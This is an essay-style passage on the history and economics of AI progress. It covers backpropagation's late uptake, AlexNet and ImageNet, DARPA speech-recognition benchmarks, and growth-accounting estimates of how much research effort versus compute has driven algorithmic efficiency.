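To train a network with hidden units, a program must calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule from calculus. The program runs an example through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next example. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in a 1986 article in *Nature*.

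Other people had discovered versions of backpropagation several times before then (MIT FutureTech, *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, 2026). LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, blames slow computers for the delay. Multiplication used to be so slow that researchers used units whose output was either on or off, which let programs use addition instead. Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly, because it uses the slope of that output, and an on-off unit has no usable slope. LeCun thinks smooth units became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second, in the 1980s.

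That could explain why few people tried them, but slow computers did not rule out the discovery. A network for exclusive-or needs only nine adjustable numbers, and each training example takes roughly 50 arithmetic operations, so a thousand passes through the four inputs take about 200,000. ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, managed about 500 operations per second and could have done the arithmetic in about seven minutes, leaving aside its tiny memory. Widrow's group had much faster machines. The two decades before 1986 are the strongest evidence that neglect mattered, although Widrow's experience suggests that a few additional capable researchers might have missed the idea too.

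### What the persistent groups achieved

Some groups kept working on neural networks while the field was unfashionable, so their results give an idea of what a larger effort could have achieved on the same computers.

In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari published a method in 1967 for training layered classifiers by small corrections along the slope of the error. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the broadcaster NHK's laboratories, described the neocognitron, a network that applied the same small detectors across a whole image so that it could recognise a character in different positions. He did not use backpropagation to train it.

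LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and built a convolutional network, which has a similar layout but learns through backpropagation. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread about 5 per cent of new digits. LeCun reports that by the late 1990s a later version was reading between 10 and 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States. This valuable capability arrived long before researchers began using graphics chips to train neural networks.

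A neural network that reads digits could probably have arrived before 1989. The 1989 network used about 64,000 multiplications per image, and researchers trained it on roughly 168,000 images, counting repeats. Including the backward pass, training took around 6 × 10^10 FLOP. A good university minicomputer of the late 1970s, running about 100,000 operations per second, could have done that in about a week. The obstacles around 1980 were the lack of a known training method and of scanned digits, and more researchers could have helped with both.

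Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, worked on networks for sequences and images. In 1997, Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a design that lets a network retain information over many steps. The group trained image networks on graphics chips before AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* puts the training compute for one of the group's 2011 networks at 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP on four processors, about a twentieth of AlexNet's total.

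Around 2003, Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York used money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research to run workshops and summer schools. LeCun says they explicitly aimed to revive interest in neural networks. By 2007 they had attracted enough researchers to give the field a new name, deep learning. In 2009 Hinton took the approach to Microsoft for a summer project on speech. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Haigh quotes, within months he and two students matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

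So a small number of people produced most of the ideas behind AlexNet on modest budgets. They had their greatest success with digits and speech, where examples were plentiful. LeCun recalls that computer-vision researchers largely ignored convolutional networks even when these set records at detecting pedestrians. He is not a neutral witness, but outsiders had a similar impression. The journalist Timothy Lee recalls in *How a stubborn computer scientist accidentally launched the deep learning boom* that a 2008 AI course at Princeton left him thinking neural networks had become a backwater.

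### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling in the late 2000s. They took the pictures from the web and paid online workers to check the labels. Lee reports that a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". From 2010, researchers competed each year to classify photographs from a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images.

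Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 contest with a deep convolutional network, AlexNet. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. These cards do many multiplications at once, which suits a neural network because its units all perform the same simple calculation. By LeCun's account, the error rate (the share of images whose correct label was not among a system's five guesses) fell from 25 to 16 per cent. Within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

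According to a researcher who spoke to Cardon and colleagues, leading figures in computer vision objected at the conference where the team presented its result that the method could not work for general object recognition. Li asked LeCun whether the models differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. This is the recollection of one person who was there, and it is obviously embellished, since the witness also describes Krizhevsky as looking 17. LeCun later credited better methods as well as data and graphics chips. AlexNet used simpler units that are easier to train in deep networks, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

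### Neglect, hardware or data?

The case for neglect is that a small community finds ideas slowly. Researchers could have invented AlexNet's simpler units and dropout without fast computers. Rebuilding the 1989 digit network with methods discovered since then cuts its errors by about 60 per cent, using the same number of images and about four times the computation. A community ten times the size might well have found some of those methods in the 1990s. It would also have written better software. LeCun and Léon Bottou had to build their own neural-network simulator, starting in 1987, and it became open source only in 2002, when few people wanted it.

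Money and computers were also available for other approaches. Epoch AI's list of large training runs includes two language models from 2007 that worked by counting word sequences. They used 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, both more than AlexNet used in 2012. So by 2007 at least one organisation had the money and computers for a training run of AlexNet's size, and used them for another approach.

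The boom in neural networks after 1986 is the main difficulty for the neglect explanation. Publicity around backpropagation brought in researchers, companies and government money, and Bell Labs and others spent years designing special chips. By the mid-1990s the enthusiasm had faded. If neglect had been the only obstacle, those years should have produced more than systems for reading digits and cheques.

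Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, offered another explanation in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery." She argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Ordinary processors carried out one instruction after another, which suited the step-by-step logic of symbolic AI. Neural networks needed many multiplications at once, and the affordable chips that could do this came from the video-game industry. Hooker's argument is partly about luck, since nobody designed the first graphics chips to help neural networks.

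MIT FutureTech makes the stronger claim that hardware efficiency has been the binding constraint on AI for 70 years. It estimates that training a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus would have cost about $9 billion trillion on 1946 hardware and about $12 billion on 2012 hardware. It also argues that faster computers would have led researchers to the missing algorithms sooner, because impressive results show which directions are worth pursuing.

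These estimates are persuasive about 1946, but they suggest that the chips of 2012 left room for far larger models than anyone trained. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* calculates that 16 million graphics cards of the kind used for AlexNet could have trained a model the size of GPT-4 in three months, with the cards costing about $5 billion. That run would have been about 200 million times larger than AlexNet's. Over the following decade, AI developers were therefore limited more by what they knew how to do and were willing to spend than by the chips available.

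Hardware also depends partly on attention, because people choose which chips to design. But the attempts to design chips for neural networks went badly. A Bell Labs chip called ANNA could run a character-reading network about 500 times faster than the best workstation of its day. The company nearly put it into commercial use, then chose software on general-purpose signal processors instead. LeCun concludes that such chips were too inflexible and that graphics chips succeeded because they were cheap, programmable and widely available. More money for specialized chips in 1990 might not have helped much.

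The remaining explanation is a lack of data. LeCun says that before the internet, large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as reading handwriting and recognising speech. Neural networks did well at those same tasks, as one would expect if data were the main constraint. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that deep learning took over because it benefited more than other methods from large datasets and new computing technology, not because of a major intellectual advance. They are right about the broad pattern but probably undervalue the many smaller improvements in method.

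One experiment from 2000 helps to separate these explanations, because the researchers had fast hardware but lacked data and a deep design. In *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, Aberdeen and colleagues (2000) connected ordinary PCs into a cluster that cost $150,913 and used it to train a network with 1.73 million adjustable weights, which was huge for the time. The network had only one hidden layer. It got 33 per cent of its test examples wrong, because it had too few real examples to learn from and partly memorised the ones it had.

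### Could anyone have trained AlexNet in the 1990s?

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of at most 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so its training took at most about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Real programs reach only part of a chip's maximum speed, and at a third of that speed the total would be about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The table shows how long other machines would have taken to do the same amount of arithmetic.

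| Machine | Speed (FLOP per second) | Time for 5 × 10^17 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical research workstation, 1990s | 10^7 | about 1,600 years |
| One PC with carefully tuned software, 2000 | 1.1 × 10^9 | about 15 years |
| Aberdeen and colleagues' PC cluster, 2000 | 1.6 × 10^11 | about 5 weeks |
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 | 1.07 × 10^12 | about 5.4 days |
| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | about 10^12 in practice | 5 to 6 days |

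The workstation figure comes from LeCun, and the speed of ASCI Red from TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. Two cards at around $300 each did roughly as much useful arithmetic as the world's fastest computer had done 15 years earlier. Training AlexNet in the 1990s would have been physically possible for the US government, but not for a university researcher.

ASCI Red had enough memory to train AlexNet. The 1.2 million training images, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, take up about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, and ASCI Red had 594 gigabytes of working memory, according to Mattson and Henry's *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*.

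But five days is too optimistic. TOP500 measures speed on a standard linear algebra problem. Training a network across more than 4,500 connected computers would have been slower, because the computers have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. Aberdeen and colleagues found that this communication took up most of the time when each processor had little data to work on. At a third of its measured speed, ASCI Red would have taken about 16 days.

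The trial runs matter far more. Nobody in 1997 knew how many layers to use, how to set the starting weights or which units to choose, and researchers learn these things mainly through failed experiments. A hundred full-sized runs at 5.4 days each would have occupied the whole machine for a year and a half, and a thousand would have taken 15 years. Smaller networks can answer some of these questions, but others arise only at full size. The US Department of Energy had paid for ASCI Red to run defence simulations and would have needed an extraordinary reason to give it up for an unfashionable method. Hinton's students could experiment and fail on cheap graphics cards without asking anyone's permission.

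Better methods would have shortened each run. By 2020, researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, or roughly 10^16 FLOP. A single well-tuned PC from 2000 could have done that much computation in about four months. But researchers found those methods through a decade of experiments on far faster machines, so four months is an unrealistic best case that assumes someone in 2000 already knew them.

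The labelled images are the other large omission. Checking 1.2 million pictures three times each, at five seconds per check, would take 5,000 hours, which a research grant could have covered in the 1990s. Finding the pictures would have been much harder. Li's team could collect photographs of a thousand kinds of object because millions of people had bought digital cameras and put their pictures online. In 1997 someone would have had to photograph or scan most of the pictures.

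### How many years could attention have saved?

The answer depends on the capability. Computers were probably adequate for reading digits by the late 1970s, and Bell Labs had a working network in 1989. More attention could plausibly have brought this capability five to ten years sooner. This assumes a larger community would have found backpropagation, or rediscovered it and recognised its value, by about 1980, and that a post office or bank would have paid for scanned digits then.

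With more research attention, neural networks could plausibly have recognised objects in photographs at AlexNet's level about two to seven years earlier, between 2005 and 2010. This range depends on several assumptions.

The earliest date at which a group could have trained a deep network depends on the price of computing. Aberdeen and colleagues paid 92 cents for each million operations per second in 2000. A small laboratory with $10,000 to spend and a month to wait would have needed a price 18 times lower, about 5 cents. If prices halved every 18 months, they reached that level around 2006. A group with a $150,000 grant could have afforded the computers sooner, but it would have lacked photographs to train on until a few years into the 2000s. By about 2005, a well-funded group could have had both the computers and the photographs, but it would also have needed to know roughly how to train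 a deep network.

The latest date allows time for the trial runs. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to general programming, and researchers then lost much less time to failed experiments. If they needed CUDA to learn how to train deep networks, even a much larger community would not have reached the result until about 2009 or 2010. The Swiss networks of 2011 also suggest that the field was close to it by then, even without Krizhevsky.

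Bringing object recognition forward by more than ten years would have required a sponsor to buy supercomputer time and a million scanned photographs in the 1990s, for a method that had not yet won any comparable contest. The years gained for the two capabilities also can't be added together. If researchers had discovered backpropagation in 1970, they would have built digit readers sooner and trained more specialists, but they would still have had to wait for cheap computers and online photographs before their networks could recognise a thousand kinds of object. Neglect probably accounts for less than a fifth of the 43-year wait for that capability between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet.

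## How did funders and benchmarks turn AI towards learning from data?

AlexNet changed computer vision within two years partly because it won a public contest whose entrants had all agreed to use the same photographs. Funders had introduced such contests to AI in the 1980s, starting with speech recognition, because they wanted to know what they were getting for their money. The contests eventually determined much of what researchers worked on, and they favoured methods that learn from data over rules written by people.

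In a benchmark contest, research groups run their systems on unseen test data and compare scores, usually for accuracy. A newcomer can see from the scores which result to beat without first mastering the field's theories. A funder with no technical background can see whether this year's system makes fewer mistakes than last year's. A reviewer can check a claim of progress against one number, whereas a theory of language takes longer to judge and is more open to dispute. Students, money and publications therefore tend to go to whatever the score measures.

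Before the contests, DARPA's managers had little of this information. Koch and Peterson quote an official history in which a manager's information about a project "came from atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings.

### ARPA's first speech programme

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. According to the National Research Council, Lawrence Roberts of ARPA started a speech programme two years later against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and he committed $3 million a year for five years, mostly to five groups.

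These goals were unusually specific for AI at the time. Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the finished system had to get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. His group built several systems in turn. Hearsay-I (1972) had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and it got 45 per cent of words wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon (1974), built by the graduate student James Baker, put all this knowledge into one network of probabilities. It was more accurate than Hearsay-I but 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy (1976) kept the single network, dropped Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and followed only the most promising paths through it. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, Harpy got 3 per cent of words wrong and got the meaning wrong 5 per cent of the time.

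By these figures, the $15 million programme succeeded. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some of DARPA's own managers concluded that it had failed. The agency ended the programme without paying for the planned second stage.

### Counting words at IBM

IBM started its own speech research in 1972 because, as Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, its planners worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. Speech recognition looked likely to use a lot of it. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist, came to IBM for a summer job and ended up running the group. Only four of its members knew anything about speech.

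The group treated speech recognition as decoding a message sent over a noisy line. Given a recording A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W). P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say W at all. Suppose P(A|W) is 0.03 for "late ships" and 0.02 for "eight ships", but people say "eight ships" ten times as often. The program then chooses "eight ships" because its product is larger, even though "late ships" fits the sound better.

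The group needed a way to estimate both probabilities. A linguist on loan to the group offered to "just make a little grammar" of English, but never did. From about 1978 the group instead estimated the chance of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences in IBM's internal correspondence. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion such sequences. Most never appear in any collection of text, and a simple count would treat them as impossible, so the group mixed in the counts for word pairs and single words. Anyone who could find more text could then improve the system without knowing more about language.

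By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time. Users had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. Jelinek gives no error rates, so we can't directly compare Tangora with Harpy.

These ideas spread slowly. The group published its approach in 1975 and 1976 and taught courses on it between 1980 and 1986. A reviewer for a 1988 linguistics conference rejected the group's paper applying the same mathematics to translation, commenting that "the crude force of computers is not science".

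### The common evaluations

DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984. Koch and Peterson report that a year later programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which the most accurate system would win the grant and every entrant would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first one in 1987. A 2011 talk abstract from the American scientific association AAAS describes the competitions' original purpose as protection against fraud. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that America would not have funded any other kind of programme at the time. If they are right, the competitions increased the total effort in speech research as well as redirecting it.

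According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 contest was between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. Dragon and the IBM systems had used the same idea. BBN won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the next year, when five more teams took part.

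The first contest was less even than this suggests. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, which handled the scoring, explains in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988) that BBN's main test used 100 sentences from four speakers, and that BBN had adapted its system to each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon's test used a different 100 sentences from ten speakers, and its system had to work without such training, which is harder. In June 1988 the organisers began using the same recordings for all systems. The Bureau also had to impose a standard spelling for scoring, because BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words and the official word list treated it as one.

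The best systems of October 1987 got about 96 per cent of words right on questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Their total error, which also counts extra words they inserted, was about 6.5 per cent. Harpy's error was 3 per cent, but its task was probably much easier. Speech researchers measure difficulty by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a system must choose between at each point. The grammar for the very similar 1988 tests had a perplexity of about 60. Jelinek gives a figure of 2 for ARPA's 1970s project, although he uses the name of the 1980s task and may have confused the two. Systems did much worse without a grammar, and in the worst results they recognised only about 20 per cent of words.

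The annual tests led every participant to adopt the most successful techniques quickly, according to the National Research Council. Carnegie Mellon, one of the participants, used hidden Markov models in its 1987 Sphinx system, as Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*. Baker had built Dragon at the same university 13 years earlier, yet Carnegie Mellon still entered a rule-based system in the first contest. Two years of common tests more or less settled an argument that had lasted through a decade of papers and courses. The tests weren't the only cause, because work on Sphinx had probably begun before the first results came in, and statistical methods had also become more practical. Koch and Peterson explain that linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering" largely because earlier researchers lacked the computers and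 data to train them.

By the late 1990s the organisers had moved on to news broadcasts. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998), in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*, report that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2 to 13.5 per cent in a year. Among systems that took less than ten times the length of the recording to process it, the best had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, so limiting computation raised the error rate by about as much as it had fallen that year.

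| Stage | Effort | Data | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA, 1971–76 | $3 million a year, five main groups | Largely hand-coded knowledge | University mainframe | 3% of words wrong, 1,011 words, restricted sentences |
| IBM, 1972–84 | One company group | Office correspondence | Several array processors | 5,000 words with pauses, in real time |
| DARPA tests, 1987 | BBN and Carnegie Mellon | Shared recordings of set sentences | Replies in about ten times the length of the sentence | 6.5% total error, about 1,000 words |
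| DARPA tests, 1998 | Groups from several countries | Recorded news broadcasts | No speed limit for the best score | 13.5% total error |

In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) found that machines' error rates were still often more than ten times those of people, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud.

The date when dictation reached ordinary users depended more on the speed of desktop computers than on benchmark contests. In the late 1970s Baker and his wife Janet, then at IBM, had a program that took about an hour to decode one sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, but did not set up a team to build a continuous dictation product until late 1993, when they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough. Huang and colleagues write that the company succeeded by using simpler algorithms that made good use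 of the available computing power, not by achieving lower error rates.

The people who ran the contests credit testing with only part of the progress. In an article summarised by AAAI, the American AI society, Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman also credit several years of strong funding, larger collections of data and faster computers. Because all of these increased together, we can't tell from the history of speech recognition how much the tests contributed.

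### Did AI gain from giving up its own agenda?

Koch and Peterson make the much broader claim that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field "ceded autonomy to external actors", and largely because it did. In their account, AI researchers chose their own problems until the late 1980s and could not agree even on what intelligence was. DARPA then chose the problems for them, and large companies increasingly did so after 2012. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the tests, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 publication venues between 1993 and 2018.

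The causal claim is much less certain than the order of events. Twenty-five years passed between the first speech contest and AlexNet, during which computers became vastly faster and the internet supplied millions of photographs. The method that won the speech contests also predated them. Baker and the IBM group developed it in the 1970s, when no common test rewarded it. IBM's managers had chosen the problem, which fits the argument, but they expected the group to need linguists. The history of speech recognition suggests that contests are better at spreading good methods than at producing them.

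Koch and Peterson's data are better evidence that newcomers chose deep learning than that anyone abandoned other methods. They searched the papers for terms linked to five approaches and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. Deep learning rose steeply from 2013. They write that rival methods "effectively faded away", but their chart shows these methods holding steady. They acknowledge in a footnote that a constant number of papers means a falling share because the field was growing. For example, a method with 500 papers a year would fall from 10 per cent of the field to 2.5 per cent if the total rose from 5,000 to 20,000. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, repeats the stronger claim that the older methods rapidly disappeared.

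### Work that doesn't raise scores

Koch and Peterson argue that when reviewers want a record score, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. For example, they say machine-learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from few examples looked good even if another method overtook it with more data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these charts, so researchers have less reason to work on learning from small amounts of data. Koch and Peterson say researchers also have less reason to work on systems that people can understand or that use little electricity. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of their article, adds that the effect reinforces itself, because large neural networks are too opaque to judge by theory, which leaves reviewers more dependent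 on scores.

The worry that benchmarks narrow research is older than deep learning. In 1999 the National Research Council suggested that DARPA's speech tests may have narrowed the range of approaches. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists further complaints, including that researchers tune their systems to quirks of the test data. The loss from this narrowing is very hard to estimate, because nobody can count the research that people chose not to do.

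Defenders of benchmarks reply that contests give outsiders a fair chance. Hidden Markov models won even though many linguists despised them, and AlexNet won with a method that most of computer vision had ignored. Expert judgement did worse in at least one case, when a reviewer rejected IBM's translation paper, whose approach later dominated the field. The AAAS abstract suggests that lower barriers to entry may be among the most important effects of common tests. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also defends machine-learning researchers' practice of putting test data online. Statisticians had advised locking the data away, because repeated use invites people to fit their systems to it, but the book calls ignoring this advice "the mistake that made machine learning" because the practice worked anyway.

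The defenders are right when an outsider's method can already beat its rivals on the chosen task, with the data and computers of the day. But hidden Markov models, which had existed since the 1960s, would probably have lost a speech contest then. Even winning may not be enough. LeCun's group set records at detecting pedestrians, and vision researchers dismissed them. Contests can end a period of neglect quickly, but someone first has to fund a method through the years when it would lose, as IBM did for speech.

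### A few popular datasets

Researchers concentrate on a small number of tests. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 per cent. In computer vision, the top 5 per cent appeared in as many as the other 95 per cent. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers with public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car. That figure probably overstates how much robotics research focuses on driving, because it leaves out researchers who test their robots only on physical tasks.

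Some concentration is necessary, because researchers can't compare two systems tested on different data. Datasets can also be little used for reasons other than fashion. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 517 papers on software that suggests products or films. The papers used 270 datasets, but a few dominated. Some of the rarely used ones belonged to companies that did not share them, and others were too specialised to be useful elsewhere. None of these studies shows that researchers would have worked on different problems if other datasets had been popular.

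A popular benchmark also becomes less useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The speech organisers guarded against a similar problem in October 1987 by reusing sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, so that further progress would be visible. Over the following years they moved from 1,000-word vocabularies to 5,000 and 20,000 words, and then to broadcasts and telephone conversations. Each change gave the competing groups a new problem. The choice of the next test can therefore redirect a field again, and Koch and Peterson report that companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks that AI researchers use.

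## How much of AI progress can be credited to research effort?

Across AI as a whole, as in speech recognition, money, data and computers have grown together. Economists try to separate their contributions through growth accounting. They measure how fast each input has grown, estimate how strongly output responds to it, and calculate how much of the output growth it can explain. For AI, the two main inputs are compute and research effort.

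### Effective compute

Growth accounting for AI usually starts from effective compute, written A × C. C is physical compute, the number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. A is algorithmic efficiency, how much one FLOP achieves compared with a FLOP in some base year. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the FLOP, A triples. A developer who adopts the method and also uses four times as much physical compute has 12 times as much effective compute.

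Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate it as a residual, the improvement that growth in physical compute doesn't explain. The estimate therefore includes the effects of new network designs, cleaner data, better tuning and anything else that helps without adding FLOP, along with any errors in the compute figures.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of the growth of A, and they differ a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that A grows threefold a year for pretraining, the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text. Later estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These factors multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their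 logarithms. Algorithms then account for about 42 per cent of the growth in effective compute if A triples every year, and about 60 per cent if it rises tenfold.

Benchmarks saturate quickly, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on one scale. A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Their estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take from this work a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or a more than sixfold increase a year.

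We can also divide the credit for growth in AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) adopts an estimate that algorithmic progress produced 46 per cent of the growth in time horizon, with a range from 31 to 71 per cent. Compute and algorithms therefore seem to have contributed roughly equally, though the range is wide. To estimate how much of the credit belongs to research effort, we also need to know how much effort it takes to improve algorithms.

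### The research equation

Economists who study AI have borrowed an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology in general:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and δ (delta) is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the growth rate changes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

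The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

We can't easily measure λ and β separately, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. Suppose that A grows at a steady rate. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That requires R^λ to rise by the same factor each year as A^β, because otherwise the two would not cancel out. In logarithms, λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A, which gives:

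λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of R

Suppose efficiency triples every year while research effort grows 2.5-fold. Then 2.5^λ = 3^β, and λ/β is log 3 divided by log 2.5, or about 1.2. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. A value of 1.2 means that each doubling of effort goes with 1.2 doublings of efficiency, or a factor of about 2.3.

In this model, progress depends far more on continued growth in total research effort than on the amount of effort at any given time. If effort stopped growing, then with λ equal to 1, efficiency would rise only about eightfold over the next five years, instead of 243-fold. If effort had always been half as large but had grown just as fast, algorithms would be only about nine months behind, because effort that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles in about nine months, so the smaller field would reach each level of effort that much later.

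### How reliable are the estimates?

Most published estimates of the returns are close to 1, but their ranges are wide. The first four rows of this table come from a comparison that Tadepalli compiled. The fourth row is Tadepalli's own estimate and measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
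| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' calibration | about 1 | none given |

Whether the returns exceed 1 matters most if AI systems take over the research themselves. For the history of AI, it matters more that all the estimates are well above zero, which suggests that additional research is useful.

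R is difficult to measure. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, which has been about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The estimates for computer vision and language models instead count the people who published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress, while a broad one includes people who didn't. Either error biases the estimate unless the number of people counted grew at the same rate as the number who contributed.

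Chan and colleagues also warn that compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from compute. Their estimates of λ for three areas of AI research average 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the pace should less than double. It seems more likely that each new group of researchers also had better computers than the last than that AI researchers benefit unusually from having more colleagues, though they may.

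The equation also treats all research effort as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, headcount is a poor measure of R, and a field could double its staff without doubling R.

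### People and experimental compute

Research effort in AI includes compute as well as people. Researchers test ideas by training models, most of which never become products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development compute for the final training of its models, and the other 90 per cent for experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a product. R therefore has to combine people, experimental compute and, now, the compute that runs AI systems as research assistants.

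Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting each one's growth by its share of spending. They assume a company spends its money where it helps most. If another dollar spent on chips would achieve more than another dollar on salaries, the company would buy chips until the two were equal. Spending shares then show how much each input contributes at the margin, or at least how much the company believes it does.

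The estimated returns to research depend on which inputs are counted. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on people, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and two thirds on experimental compute, which grows 3.3-fold. Research input, R, then grows about threefold a year. If efficiency also triples, the returns to research are 1.0, compared with 1.2 when only people are counted. More than two thirds of the growth in R comes from compute, so even the part of progress that we credit to research depends heavily on compute.

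The benefit of adding researchers without adding chips depends partly on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. If every researcher needs 100 chips to be useful, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips gains nothing by hiring more. Above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. For example, the new researchers might design experiments that need fewer chips.

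Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, according to Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, 1 per cent of the compute of a leading model, then experiments need more compute every year, and adding researchers does little to make up for a shortage. If researchers can extrapolate from small models, a large staff with few chips can still make progress. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest ones.

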